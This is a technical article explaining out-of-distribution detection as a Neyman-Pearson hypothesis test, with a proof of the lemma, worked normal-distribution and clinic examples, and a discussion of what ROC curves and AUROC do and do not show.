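# Out-of-distribution detection as a Neyman-Pearson test, and what ROC curves can and cannot say about detectors

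## What an out-of-distribution detector decides, and the two errors it can make

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data. A detector runs alongside a trained model, usually a classifier, and decides whether each new input comes from that distribution. If the detector judges that it does, the system uses the model's answer. Otherwise, the system does something else, such as raising an alarm or handing the case to a person. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters an object absent from its training data and returns control to the driver.

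Classifiers need such a component because most of them rely on what the survey calls the closed-world assumption, that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose a classifier has learned to name dishes from photographs, and a user uploads a selfie. The network computes one number per dish, called a logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. No output stands for "not food", so the classifier has to label the selfie as a dish.

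Given an out-of-distribution input, a softmax classifier sometimes spreads its probability across the classes, but it can also assign one class a high probability. The softmax uses the exponential function, so a small lead in one logit becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

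The exponential is only part of the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network will confidently label it a truck. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats. A detector that measured distance from the training data in that internal space rated a random dog as more unusual than a random picture from the training classes about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

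### Scores, thresholds and counts

An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the training distribution, p_in, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from some other distribution, p_out. The two distributions can differ in what the inputs depict, as when a new class appears. Yang and colleagues call this semantic shift, and most research on OOD detection is about it. The distributions can also differ only in how the inputs look, with the classes unchanged, which is called covariate shift. This can happen when a hospital changes its scanner.

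Nobody can write down p_in for photographs, and its edges are vague. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) remark in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training data are indisputably ID. By convention, benchmarks treat held-out images from the training dataset as ID and images from some other dataset as OOD.

A detector gives each input x a score s(x), with higher values meaning "more OOD", and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold t. It can go wrong in two ways, by flagging an ID input (a false alarm) or by letting an OOD input through (a miss). The corresponding rates are

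- false-alarm rate = probability that s(x) > t when x comes from p_in,
- detection rate = probability that s(x) > t when x comes from p_out,

and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Prevalence, written π, is the share of all inputs in deployment that are OOD.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) uses a classifier for a few kinds of skin lesion as its motivating case. In a clinic, the classifier will also receive pictures of other skin conditions and of skin with no lesion. In the invented example below, 10,000 images arrive in a year, and 200 of them are of these unfamiliar kinds.

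| | ID images | OOD images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 490 | 160 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 9,310 | 40 | 9,350 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate is 490/9,800, or 5%. The detection rate is 160/200, or 80%, which leaves a miss rate of 20%. Prevalence is 200/10,000, or 2%. Each error rate uses a single column of the table, so neither would change if the clinic received ten times as many unfamiliar images, although the counts would.

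Accuracy, the share of images the detector sorts correctly, is a misleading summary of the table. This detector sorts 9,470 of the 10,000 images correctly, or 94.7%, but one that never flags anything would score 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against accuracy because always guessing the larger group gives high accuracy when that group is much larger than the other.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the clinic raises t, perhaps only 98 ID images set off an alarm (1%), but the detector might catch only 110 of the 200 OOD images (55%). Guérin and colleagues say that false alarms reduce availability, because the system withholds good answers, and that misses reduce safety.

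The two rates also differ in what a designer can know beforehand. The false-alarm rate depends on the score, the threshold and p_in, and the designer has samples from p_in. The detection rate also depends on p_out. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much it can vary with p_out, using ODIN, a detector built on softmax probabilities, and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set so that 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images raised a false alarm, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, which shows everyday objects, and 50.9% of the images from SVHN, which shows house numbers.

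### Which class is "positive"

The meaning of terms such as "true-positive rate" depends on which group is called positive, and this differs between papers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat ID inputs as positive, some treat OOD inputs as positive, and some leave it unspecified. From here on, positive means flagged as OOD, so the false-positive rate is the false-alarm rate and the true-positive rate is the detection rate.

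The choice of positive class can change what a metric measures. A popular metric is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR@95. With OOD as the positive class, it is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. These numbers describe different trade-offs for the same detector, and there is no general way to compute one from the other.

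Li and colleagues treat ID as the positive class. For scores computed from the outputs of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they report an average FPR@95 of over 60%. With OOD as positive, this is a miss rate above 60% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or a detection rate below 40%. A reader who mistook the figure for a false-alarm rate would misunderstand how these detectors fail. The area under the ROC curve, the field's most common summary, stays the same when the classes are swapped, provided the sign of the score changes too.

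### The maximum-softmax-probability baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel also supplied the score from which most later work starts. It takes the largest of the classifier's class probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of trouble. In the direction used here, the score is

s(x) = 1 − max over k of p(k | x),

where p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. If a three-class network outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the score is 0.30. The method needs no retraining and no examples of OOD inputs.

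The score can detect random noise despite the 91% confidence that noise received, because it only has to put inputs in the right order. The digit classifier usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so a randomly chosen noise image got a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen digit about 90% of the time. Across the image datasets in the paper, the equivalent figure ranged from 85% to 99%. It was only 61% for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newswire and tested on weblogs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblog text was unusually close to the training data.

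The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the practice of pairing existing datasets to make a benchmark. The problem is older, and *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) traces it to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on checking whether a neural network's inputs are novel.

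The baseline still compares well with newer scores. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with a range of them on six image datasets, judging each by how well it caught the classifier's mistakes. No method from the literature beat the baseline across the whole range of conditions. Specialised OOD scores did better when the new inputs were very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, but their advantage mostly disappeared with subtler changes.

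### Outliers, OOD inputs and mistakes

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to detect inputs from a different distribution and to detect ordinary test inputs that the classifier got wrong. The older problem of outlier detection is to find inputs that are rare. People easily confuse these three properties of an input.

Whether an input is rare depends only on p_in. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, use cats to illustrate the difference between a rare input and one from another distribution. If p_in is the distribution of cats, a dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier within p_in. A detector that flags the LaPerm has still raised a false alarm. Ruff and colleagues then ignore the distinction because they consider the methods for detecting either to be essentially the same.

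Flagging rare values is reasonable when the goal is only to find unusual inputs, but it fails once p_out is a definite distribution. In an example from Zhang and Wischik, the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation, say, 0.1. The value 3 is an outlier in the training data, but it is almost certainly ID because the narrow distribution practically never produces it. The value 0.05 is near the peak of the training distribution, but it is about nine times as likely under the narrow distribution (this quotient is the likelihood ratio), so it is probably OOD if the two sources are equally common. A detector that flags rare values would do the opposite, flagging 3 and accepting 0.05.

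An input can also be ambiguous without being out-of-distribution. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit between a 1 and a 7, which belongs to the training distribution although a good classifier should still be uncertain about it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a dataset with many such digits and measured how evenly a network spread its probability over the classes. This measure identified the ambiguous digits well, but it could not separate the digits as a group from pictures of clothing, for which it took almost any value.

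The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects and so deserve several labels. When Li and colleagues compared these with OOD images, scores based on the classifier's uncertainty were higher for the OOD image only about 60% of the time. The scores reflected doubt about which label to choose, and a picture of several objects also creates that doubt. By contrast, *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tested several scores that were good at finding OOD inputs and poor at finding ambiguous ones.

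A classifier can still label many shifted inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing amounts, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. If the images at factor 2 count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector will reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found similar behavior in all seven detectors it tested. With thresholds set to reject 75% of images from new classes, they discarded many more correctly classified images when those images had a covariate shift than when they did not.

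A detector that catches every OOD input won't catch every classification mistake either. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, misclassified 20.7% of its ordinary test images. A perfect OOD detector would flag none of those images, because they are ID.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor guarding a classifier should be tested on how well it detects the classifier's errors rather than on OOD labels, which they regard as a proxy for the real goal. Jaeger and colleagues agree, except when there is no classifier to guard. Li and colleagues, by contrast, accept that it is meaningful to ask whether an input comes from a different distribution, but object that scores taken from a classifier measure something else.

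Guérin and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument when the detector's only job is to stop one classifier's wrong answers. Even then, the two targets partly overlap, because the classifier cannot correctly label an input from a new class, so every such input the detector misses lets an error through. The dispute remains open for covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes in appearance make an image unsuitable for its task and call for rejection, while others are harmless, but concedes that no universal line divides them. In some uses, an input's origin matters whether or not the classifier handles it correctly. For example, a researcher may need to update the training data when a new breed of cat appears, even if the classifier correctly labels it a cat.

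## The Neyman-Pearson problem and why the likelihood ratio solves it

When the only question is where an input came from, a detector has to decide whether p_in or some other distribution produced it. Zhang and Wischik, and Lin and Gu in *FLatS* (2023), credit this formulation to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which tried out a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The statistical theory of such choices goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933).

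### The hypotheses and the constraint

In Neyman and Pearson's terms, the null hypothesis is that x comes from p_in, and the alternative is that x comes from p_out. Both hypotheses are "simple", meaning that each specifies a probability distribution completely. A test is a rule for rejecting the null hypothesis, and here rejecting it means flagging the input.

Let d(x) be the probability that the test flags x. For an ordinary threshold rule, d(x) is always 0 or 1, but the theory is tidier if a test may also toss a coin. The two rates are then

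- false-alarm rate = ∫ d(x) p_in(x) dx,
- detection rate = ∫ d(x) p_out(x) dx,

with sums in place of integrals if x takes only separate values. The Neyman-Pearson problem is to choose d so that the detection rate is as high as possible while the false-alarm rate stays at or below a limit α. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state OOD detection in this form.

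The problem treats the two errors unequally because a designer has plenty of ID data but may have no OOD data, and so can measure and limit only the false-alarm rate beforehand. This does not imply that false alarms are worse. Neyman and Pearson compared the errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and left the investigator to decide which mattered more.

Lin and Gu reverse the hypotheses, with "x is OOD" as the null. The limit α then applies to the miss rate, and a designer would need OOD samples to enforce it.

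A limit on false alarms doesn't determine a test by itself. *TSRE* (2025), for example, sets up detection as a test of the null hypothesis alone, with a rejection rule built from ID training data. But many rules satisfy the same limit. If p_in is the standard normal distribution, each of these rules flags 5% of ID inputs:

- flag x above 1.645,
- flag x below −1.645,
- flag x more than 1.96 away from zero,
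- flag x within 0.063 of zero.

Neyman and Pearson made the same point with a drawing of four regions that were equally probable under the null hypothesis. The regions therefore had the same false alarm rate, and only the alternative gave a reason to prefer one of them. The last of the four rules in the list is the best if p_out is a narrow distribution centred on zero, even though it looks absurd.

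The limit also holds only in the long run. Neyman and Pearson wanted "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not go wrong too often, and didn't expect a test to show whether each hypothesis was true. A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that a flagged input has a 5% chance of being ID. In the skin clinic described earlier, about three quarters of the flagged images were ID.

### The lemma and its proof

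The false-positive rate can be at most α. Flagging a value of x raises the false-positive rate in proportion to p_in(x) and the detection rate in proportion to p_out(x). The likelihood ratio g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is therefore the gain in detection rate per unit of false-positive rate, so the designer should flag the values with the highest ratios first and stop when the false-positive rate reaches α.

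Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example in which x can take only three values.

| x | p_in(x) | p_out(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.990 | 6.6 |

Suppose the false-alarm limit α is 0.05. The value 2 is by far the best one to flag, but always flagging it would give a false-alarm rate of 15%. Without randomization, the only rule that flags anything and stays within the limit flags the value 1, which detects 0.2% of OOD inputs. If the test instead flags the value 2 at random one time in three, the false-alarm rate is exactly 5% and the detection rate is 33%.

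The Neyman-Pearson lemma generalises this. For α between 0 and 1, the best test has the form

- d*(x) = 1 where g(x) > k,
- d*(x) = γ where g(x) = k,
- d*(x) = 0 where g(x) < k.

To find k, take the smallest number for which an ID input has a ratio above k with probability at most α. If that probability is less than α, the coin toss at the threshold spends the remainder:

γ = (α − probability that g > k) / (probability that g = k),

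where both probabilities are for ID inputs. In Dudley's example, k is 6.6 and γ is 0.05/0.15, or one third.

To prove the lemma, let d be any other test with a false-alarm rate of at most α, and consider the product

(d*(x) − d(x)) × (p_out(x) − k p_in(x)).

This product is never negative. Where g(x) is above k, the second factor is positive, and the first is at least zero because d*(x) is 1 and no probability exceeds 1. Where g(x) is below k, the second factor is negative, and the first is at most zero because d*(x) is 0. Where g(x) equals k, the second factor is zero.

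Since the product is never negative, its integral over all x isn't negative either. Multiplying out and replacing each integral with the rate it defines gives

(detection rate of d* − detection rate of d) ≥ k × (false-alarm rate of d* − false-alarm rate of d).

The false-alarm rate of d* is exactly α and that of d is at most α, so the bracket on the right is zero or positive. Since k cannot be negative, the right-hand side is also zero or positive. The detection rate of d* is therefore at least as high as that of d, which completes the proof.

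By the same argument, a rival test can match the detection rate of d* only if the product is zero almost everywhere, so it must make the same decision as d* wherever the ratio differs from k. *Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026) includes this uniqueness in its statement of the lemma.

Neyman and Pearson's own proof covers continuous densities and does not use randomization. They compared the best region with any other region that had the same false-alarm rate and set aside the part the two had in common. The remaining parts are equally probable under p_in, but the likelihood ratio is at least k in the part from the best region and at most k in the other, so replacing the first part with the second cannot increase the detection rate.

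Dudley says that scientists very rarely use randomised tests, because they don't want a random number unrelated to the experiment to decide the result. If g has a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, so the test doesn't need the coin toss.

### An example with two normal distributions

Let p_in be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let p_out be the same distribution moved to mean 2, and let α be 0.05. Dividing one density by the other gives

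g(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(2x − 2).

The ratio increases with x, so flagging inputs with a high ratio means flagging inputs with a high x. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05, so the cut-off is 1.645. The ratio there is exp(1.29), or about 3.63. The detection rate is the probability that a normal variable with mean 2 exceeds 1.645, which is about 0.64.

Probability for Data Science's *Neyman-Pearson Test* works through the general case, in which p_out has any positive mean μ and both distributions have standard deviation σ. The cut-off is 1.645σ whatever the value of μ. The mean affects only the detection rate, for which *ROC and Precision-Recall Curve*, in the same textbook, gives the formula

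detection rate = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A detector that flags rare values, those more than 1.96 from zero, also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its detection rate is only about 0.52. Half of its false alarms come from values below −1.96, where about 4 in 100,000 OOD inputs lie. In place of those values, the likelihood-ratio test flags values between 1.645 and 1.96, which produce just as many false alarms but contain about 12% of OOD inputs.

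### Scores that give the same tests

A detector can use any strictly increasing function h of g as its score instead of g itself. Since h(g(x)) exceeds h(k) exactly when g(x) exceeds k, thresholding h(g(x)) at h(k) flags the same inputs. In the example with two normal distributions, x and the log ratio, 2x − 2, are both such scores. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses an estimated log ratio as its score, with an auxiliary distribution in place of the unknown p_out.

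Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved the converse, that two scores have the same area under the ROC curve for every pair of distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Otherwise, the scores would order some pair of inputs differently, and concentrating p_in on one of those inputs and p_out on the other would give the scores different areas.

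The posterior probability that an input is OOD is another increasing function of g. By Bayes' rule, if a share π of inputs are OOD, then

P(OOD | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)) = π g(x) / (π g(x) + 1 − π).

This posterior rises with g for any π strictly between 0 and 1, as Zhang and Wischik point out. Prevalence therefore doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, but it strongly affects the posterior itself. An input at the cut-off of 1.645 has a 78% chance of being OOD if half of all inputs are OOD, but only a 7% chance if 2% are.

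A classifier trained to tell ID inputs from OOD inputs can learn this posterior without a model of either density. Suppose a share ρ of its training examples are OOD, and let c(x) be the probability of "OOD" that it outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, contributes

−ρ p_out(x) log c(x) − (1 − ρ) p_in(x) log(1 − c(x))

at each x. Setting the derivative with respect to c(x) to zero gives

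c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = g(x) × ρ / (1 − ρ).

The odds from an ideal classifier are therefore the likelihood ratio times a constant. The constant is 1 when there are equal numbers of ID and OOD examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to avoid training generative models. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the same identity to individual pixels.

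Scoring inputs by their density under the training distribution can also be a likelihood ratio test. According to Zhang and Wischik, Bishop suggested a constant p_out, which spreads novel inputs evenly over the input space. The ratio is then a constant divided by p_in(x), so ranking inputs by how low p_in(x) is is optimal against that alternative.

Bitterwolf and colleagues analyse classifiers with an extra "background" class for OOD inputs. In the ideal case, the probability of the background class is the posterior probability that the input is OOD, which is equivalent to g. A detector could instead use one minus the largest probability among the ordinary classes, as in the maximum-softmax baseline. This score isn't equivalent to the likelihood ratio, because the largest probability is the probability that the input is ID multiplied by the classifier's confidence in its best label for an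 ID input.

Two photographs can each have a 10% chance of being OOD and still get very different scores. If one is obviously a cat, with a label confidence of 0.95, its score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.15. If the other could equally be a cat or a dog, its score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. The second score is higher only because the label is uncertain. Mixing label confidence into the score cannot improve on the likelihood ratio when OOD inputs come from the p_out used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues note, however, that it makes the score less dependent on that choice of p_out, which may help when the real OOD inputs are different. The methods they compared gave similar results when trained in the same way.

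### Costs and prevalence move only the threshold

Instead of fixing α, a designer could put a price on each error. Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss and π the prevalence. The expected cost per input is

(1 − π) × C_fa × false-alarm rate + π × C_miss × (1 − detection rate).

Writing the two rates as integrals turns this into

π C_miss + ∫ d(x) × [(1 − π) C_fa p_in(x) − π C_miss p_out(x)] dx.

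The first term is the same for every test. To make the integral as small as possible, the test should flag x wherever the square bracket is negative, which is where

g(x) > (1 − π) C_fa / (π C_miss).

This is again a likelihood-ratio test. The losses assigned to errors and the prevalence affect only the threshold, so two users who disagree about both can use the same score. Neither user needs to randomize when g(x) equals the threshold, because flagging and accepting then have the same expected loss.

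In the example with two normal distributions, suppose 2% of inputs are OOD and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The ratio threshold is then 0.98/0.02 = 49, so the test flags x above about 2.95. It raises a false alarm on 0.16% of ID inputs and detects only 17% of OOD inputs. The ratio threshold of 3.63 for α = 0.05 would be right if a miss were about 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who picks 5% out of habit is implicitly assuming this weighting.

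The costs can also push the threshold below 1. In an exercise set by Dudley, 1% of a population has a disease, overlooking it costs $600,000 and a false alarm costs $500. The ratio threshold comes to 0.0825, so the test should flag a person even when the measurement is up to 12 times as likely in someone healthy. Healthy people's measurements have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and ill people's have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, both normally distributed. The best test flags measurements above about 2.67, which catches 99% of ill people and gives false alarms for 9% of healthy ones. (Strictly, it also flags measurements below −0.67, which almost never occur in either group.)

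Paplhám and colleagues give a version without π, in which the costs multiply the two error rates directly and the threshold is one cost divided by the other. These costs must already reflect how often ID and OOD inputs arrive.

### What the lemma assumes

The result is exact, but it rests on four premises.

**There is one known alternative.** A mixture of several kinds of OOD input still counts as a single p_out if the designer knows the proportions. Neyman and Pearson found that no single test was best if the alternative could lie on either side of p_in. For example, the test that flags x above 1.645 detects 64% of OOD inputs when p_out has mean 2, but about 0.01% when p_out has mean −2.

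The Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes that both densities are known. For photographs they never are, so a designer has to estimate the likelihood ratio and the threshold from samples. The result about ideal classifiers holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to that limit can be infinitely slow. A designer can still cap the false alarm rate of a badly estimated score, but the lemma no longer guarantees the highest possible detection rate.

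**The test judges one input at a time.** In Neyman and Pearson's formulation, x could also be a whole sample, and several inputs from the same source carry more evidence than one. If the inputs are independent, the likelihood ratio for the group is the product of the individual ratios. In the example with two normal distributions, testing four inputs together raises the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 64% to about 99%.

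Running several separate tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. When every input is ID, 20 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) tests each object detected in an image separately and treats the objects as independent. It suggests controlling errors across the whole image and combining evidence over the frames of a video.

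In the Neyman-Pearson problem, all false alarms count equally, and so do all misses. Neyman and Pearson wrote that, if an error is unavoidable, "it does not matter on which sample we make it". This is doubtful when a classifier will act on the accepted inputs, because rejecting an input it would have misclassified does less harm than rejecting one it would have classified correctly. The likelihood ratio does not account for the classifier's errors. Neyman and Pearson acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, saying that if someone uses the accepted samples and discards the rest, other ideas of value may become relevant, and the problem is no longer simply one of telling two hypotheses apart.

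## What the ROC curve shows and what the area under it means

Solving the Neyman-Pearson problem for a given limit α yields a test with a false-alarm rate and a detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for the tests obtained as α varies from 0 to 1.

For the two normal distributions used earlier, with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, the detection rate is 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 2). Some points on the curve are:

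| False-alarm rate | Flag x above | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.326 | 14.2 | 37% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 3.63 | 64% |
| 10% | 1.282 | 1.76 | 76% |
| 20% | 0.842 | 0.73 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.14 | 98% |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the test flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that flags inputs at random with probability α has both rates equal to α, so varying α traces the diagonal between those corners.

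Moving the threshold on any other score also traces a curve. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people use "ROC curve" both for the best achievable trade-off and for the trade-off a particular score gives. Below, "likelihood-ratio curve" refers to the best achievable one.

The "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" (ROC) is a radio or radar receiver. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who sees a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or signal plus noise. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the three may have been the first to propose the curve as a description of a detection system. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. Gneiting and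 Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, counted fewer than 50 papers a year using ROC curves up to 1990, and nearly 8,000 in 2017.

### The shape of the curve

The likelihood-ratio curve lies on or above the curve of every other score because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test has a higher detection rate than the likelihood-ratio test at any false-alarm rate α. In the example, the curve of a detector that flags values far from zero in either direction stays below the likelihood-ratio curve everywhere between the two corners.

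The slope of the likelihood-ratio test's ROC curve at any point equals the ratio threshold k used there. If a designer lowers the threshold slightly from k, the newly flagged inputs all have ratios close to k, so they are about k times as likely under p_out as under p_in. The detection rate therefore rises by about k times as much as the false-alarm rate. In the example, lowering the threshold from 3.63 to 3.03 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% and the detection rate by 3.3 percentage points.

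The slope of the curve at the best operating point thus equals the likelihood-ratio threshold that a designer derives from prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors. If 2% of inputs are OOD and both errors are equally harmful, that slope is 49, which occurs only at the far left of the curve.

The threshold falls from left to right, so the slope falls too and the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. (Gneiting and Vogel warn that machine-learning papers typically call such a curve "convex".) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) proves that the curve determines the distribution of the likelihood ratio among ID inputs and among OOD inputs, and that either distribution determines the curve.

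A detector can also operate between two points on its curve. Suppose one threshold gives false-alarm rate F₁ and detection rate D₁, and another gives F₂ and D₂. For each input, the detector tosses a coin and uses the first threshold with probability p. Its rates are then

- false-alarm rate = p F₁ + (1 − p) F₂,
- detection rate = p D₁ + (1 − p) D₂.

This point lies on the straight line, or chord, between the two original points, and changing p moves it along the chord. A designer can therefore reach any point on the upper edge of the curve's convex hull, which is the shape of a string pulled tight over the curve. In Dudley's earlier example with three possible values, never flagging gives the point (0, 0), and always flagging the value 2 gives (0.15, 0.99). Flagging that value one time in three gives (0.05, 0.33), a third of the way along the chord.

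Chords never rise above a concave curve, so randomising between thresholds cannot improve on the likelihood-ratio curve. It can improve a score that puts inputs in the wrong order. Take the earlier case in which p_in and p_out both have mean 0, but p_out has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and let the detector use x itself as the score. Here is what three rules achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate:

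| Rule | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Flag x above 1.645 | practically 0% |
| Apply the cut-off −0.19 to a random 8.7% of inputs and accept the rest | about 8% |
| Flag x within 0.063 of zero (the likelihood-ratio test) | 47% |

The second rule works because the cut-off −0.19 catches 97% of OOD inputs while flagging 57.5% of ID inputs, which is a better trade-off than the first rule's. But most of the improvement comes from reordering the scores, which randomisation cannot do.

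A dent in the ROC curve, where it stops being concave, therefore means that the score orders inputs badly. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when the probability that an input is OOD never falls as its score rises. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) shows that a concave curve made by thresholding a score is Neyman-Pearson optimal. It also gives a procedure for turning a dented curve into the likelihood-ratio curve without knowing the densities of the score.

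"Optimal" here means the best anyone can do with that score. A score can discard information about the input and still have a concave curve. In the example with means 0 and 2, a detector that uses only the first of four inputs from the same source has a concave curve, although testing all four together would catch far more. A better score may therefore exist even when the curve has no dents. A dent shows that a score needs repair, unless it is just noise, as some dents are in the jagged curves drawn from small samples.

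### The area as a ranking probability

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half.

To see why, imagine lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest. As it passes a value t, the curve moves right by the share of ID inputs that score t. Its height at that moment is the probability that an OOD input scores above t. The area adds up these heights, each multiplied by the corresponding step to the right, so it is the average height over all ID inputs:

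AUROC = P(s(X_out) > s(X_in)) + ½ P(s(X_out) = s(X_in)),

where X_out and X_in are independent random inputs from p_out and p_in. The half comes from tied scores. When the threshold passes a score that both groups share, the curve moves right and up together, along the diagonal of a small rectangle, and half of the rectangle lies under the diagonal.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made this interpretation familiar in radiology. They credit it to David Green and John Swets, who had studied observers choosing which of two stimuli contained a signal, and they stress that the proof assumes nothing about the shapes of the distributions. Their worked example uses brain scans that one reader rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal):

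| Rating | Normal patients | Abnormal patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | 33 |
| Total | 58 | 51 |

Pairing each of the 58 normal patients with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal patient has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and the ratings are equal in 310. Counting each tie as half, the area is therefore (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893. Joining the points of the reader's ROC curve with straight lines and measuring the area under them gives the same number. This number is also the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another.

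For the normal distributions with means 0 and 2, the difference X_out − X_in is itself normal, with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The score x has the same order as the likelihood ratio, so

AUROC = P(X_out − X_in > 0) = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92.

No score can have a larger area on this pair of distributions, because no ROC curve rises above the likelihood-ratio curve. The detector that flags values far from zero in either direction has an area of about 0.86. Probability for Data Science makes the same comparison for two distributions that are closer together and gets 0.86 for the likelihood ratio and 0.75 for the two-sided rule. Reversing the likelihood-ratio score gives an area of 0.14, which is one minus the original.

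The area under the ROC curve is also the average detection rate when every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100% counts equally. Half of that range lies above 50%, where few detectors would be useful. An AUROC of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean the detector catches 92% of OOD inputs at a useful threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector in this example catches only 64%.

Two detectors can have the same area under the ROC curve but different detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows two curves with equal areas. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, one has a detection rate of 80% and the other 50%.

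### Why benchmarks use it

Benchmark designers have to compare detectors without knowing where people will use them. The ROC curve is useful here because it doesn't require choosing a threshold or weighing false alarms against missed detections, and neither of its rates depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are.

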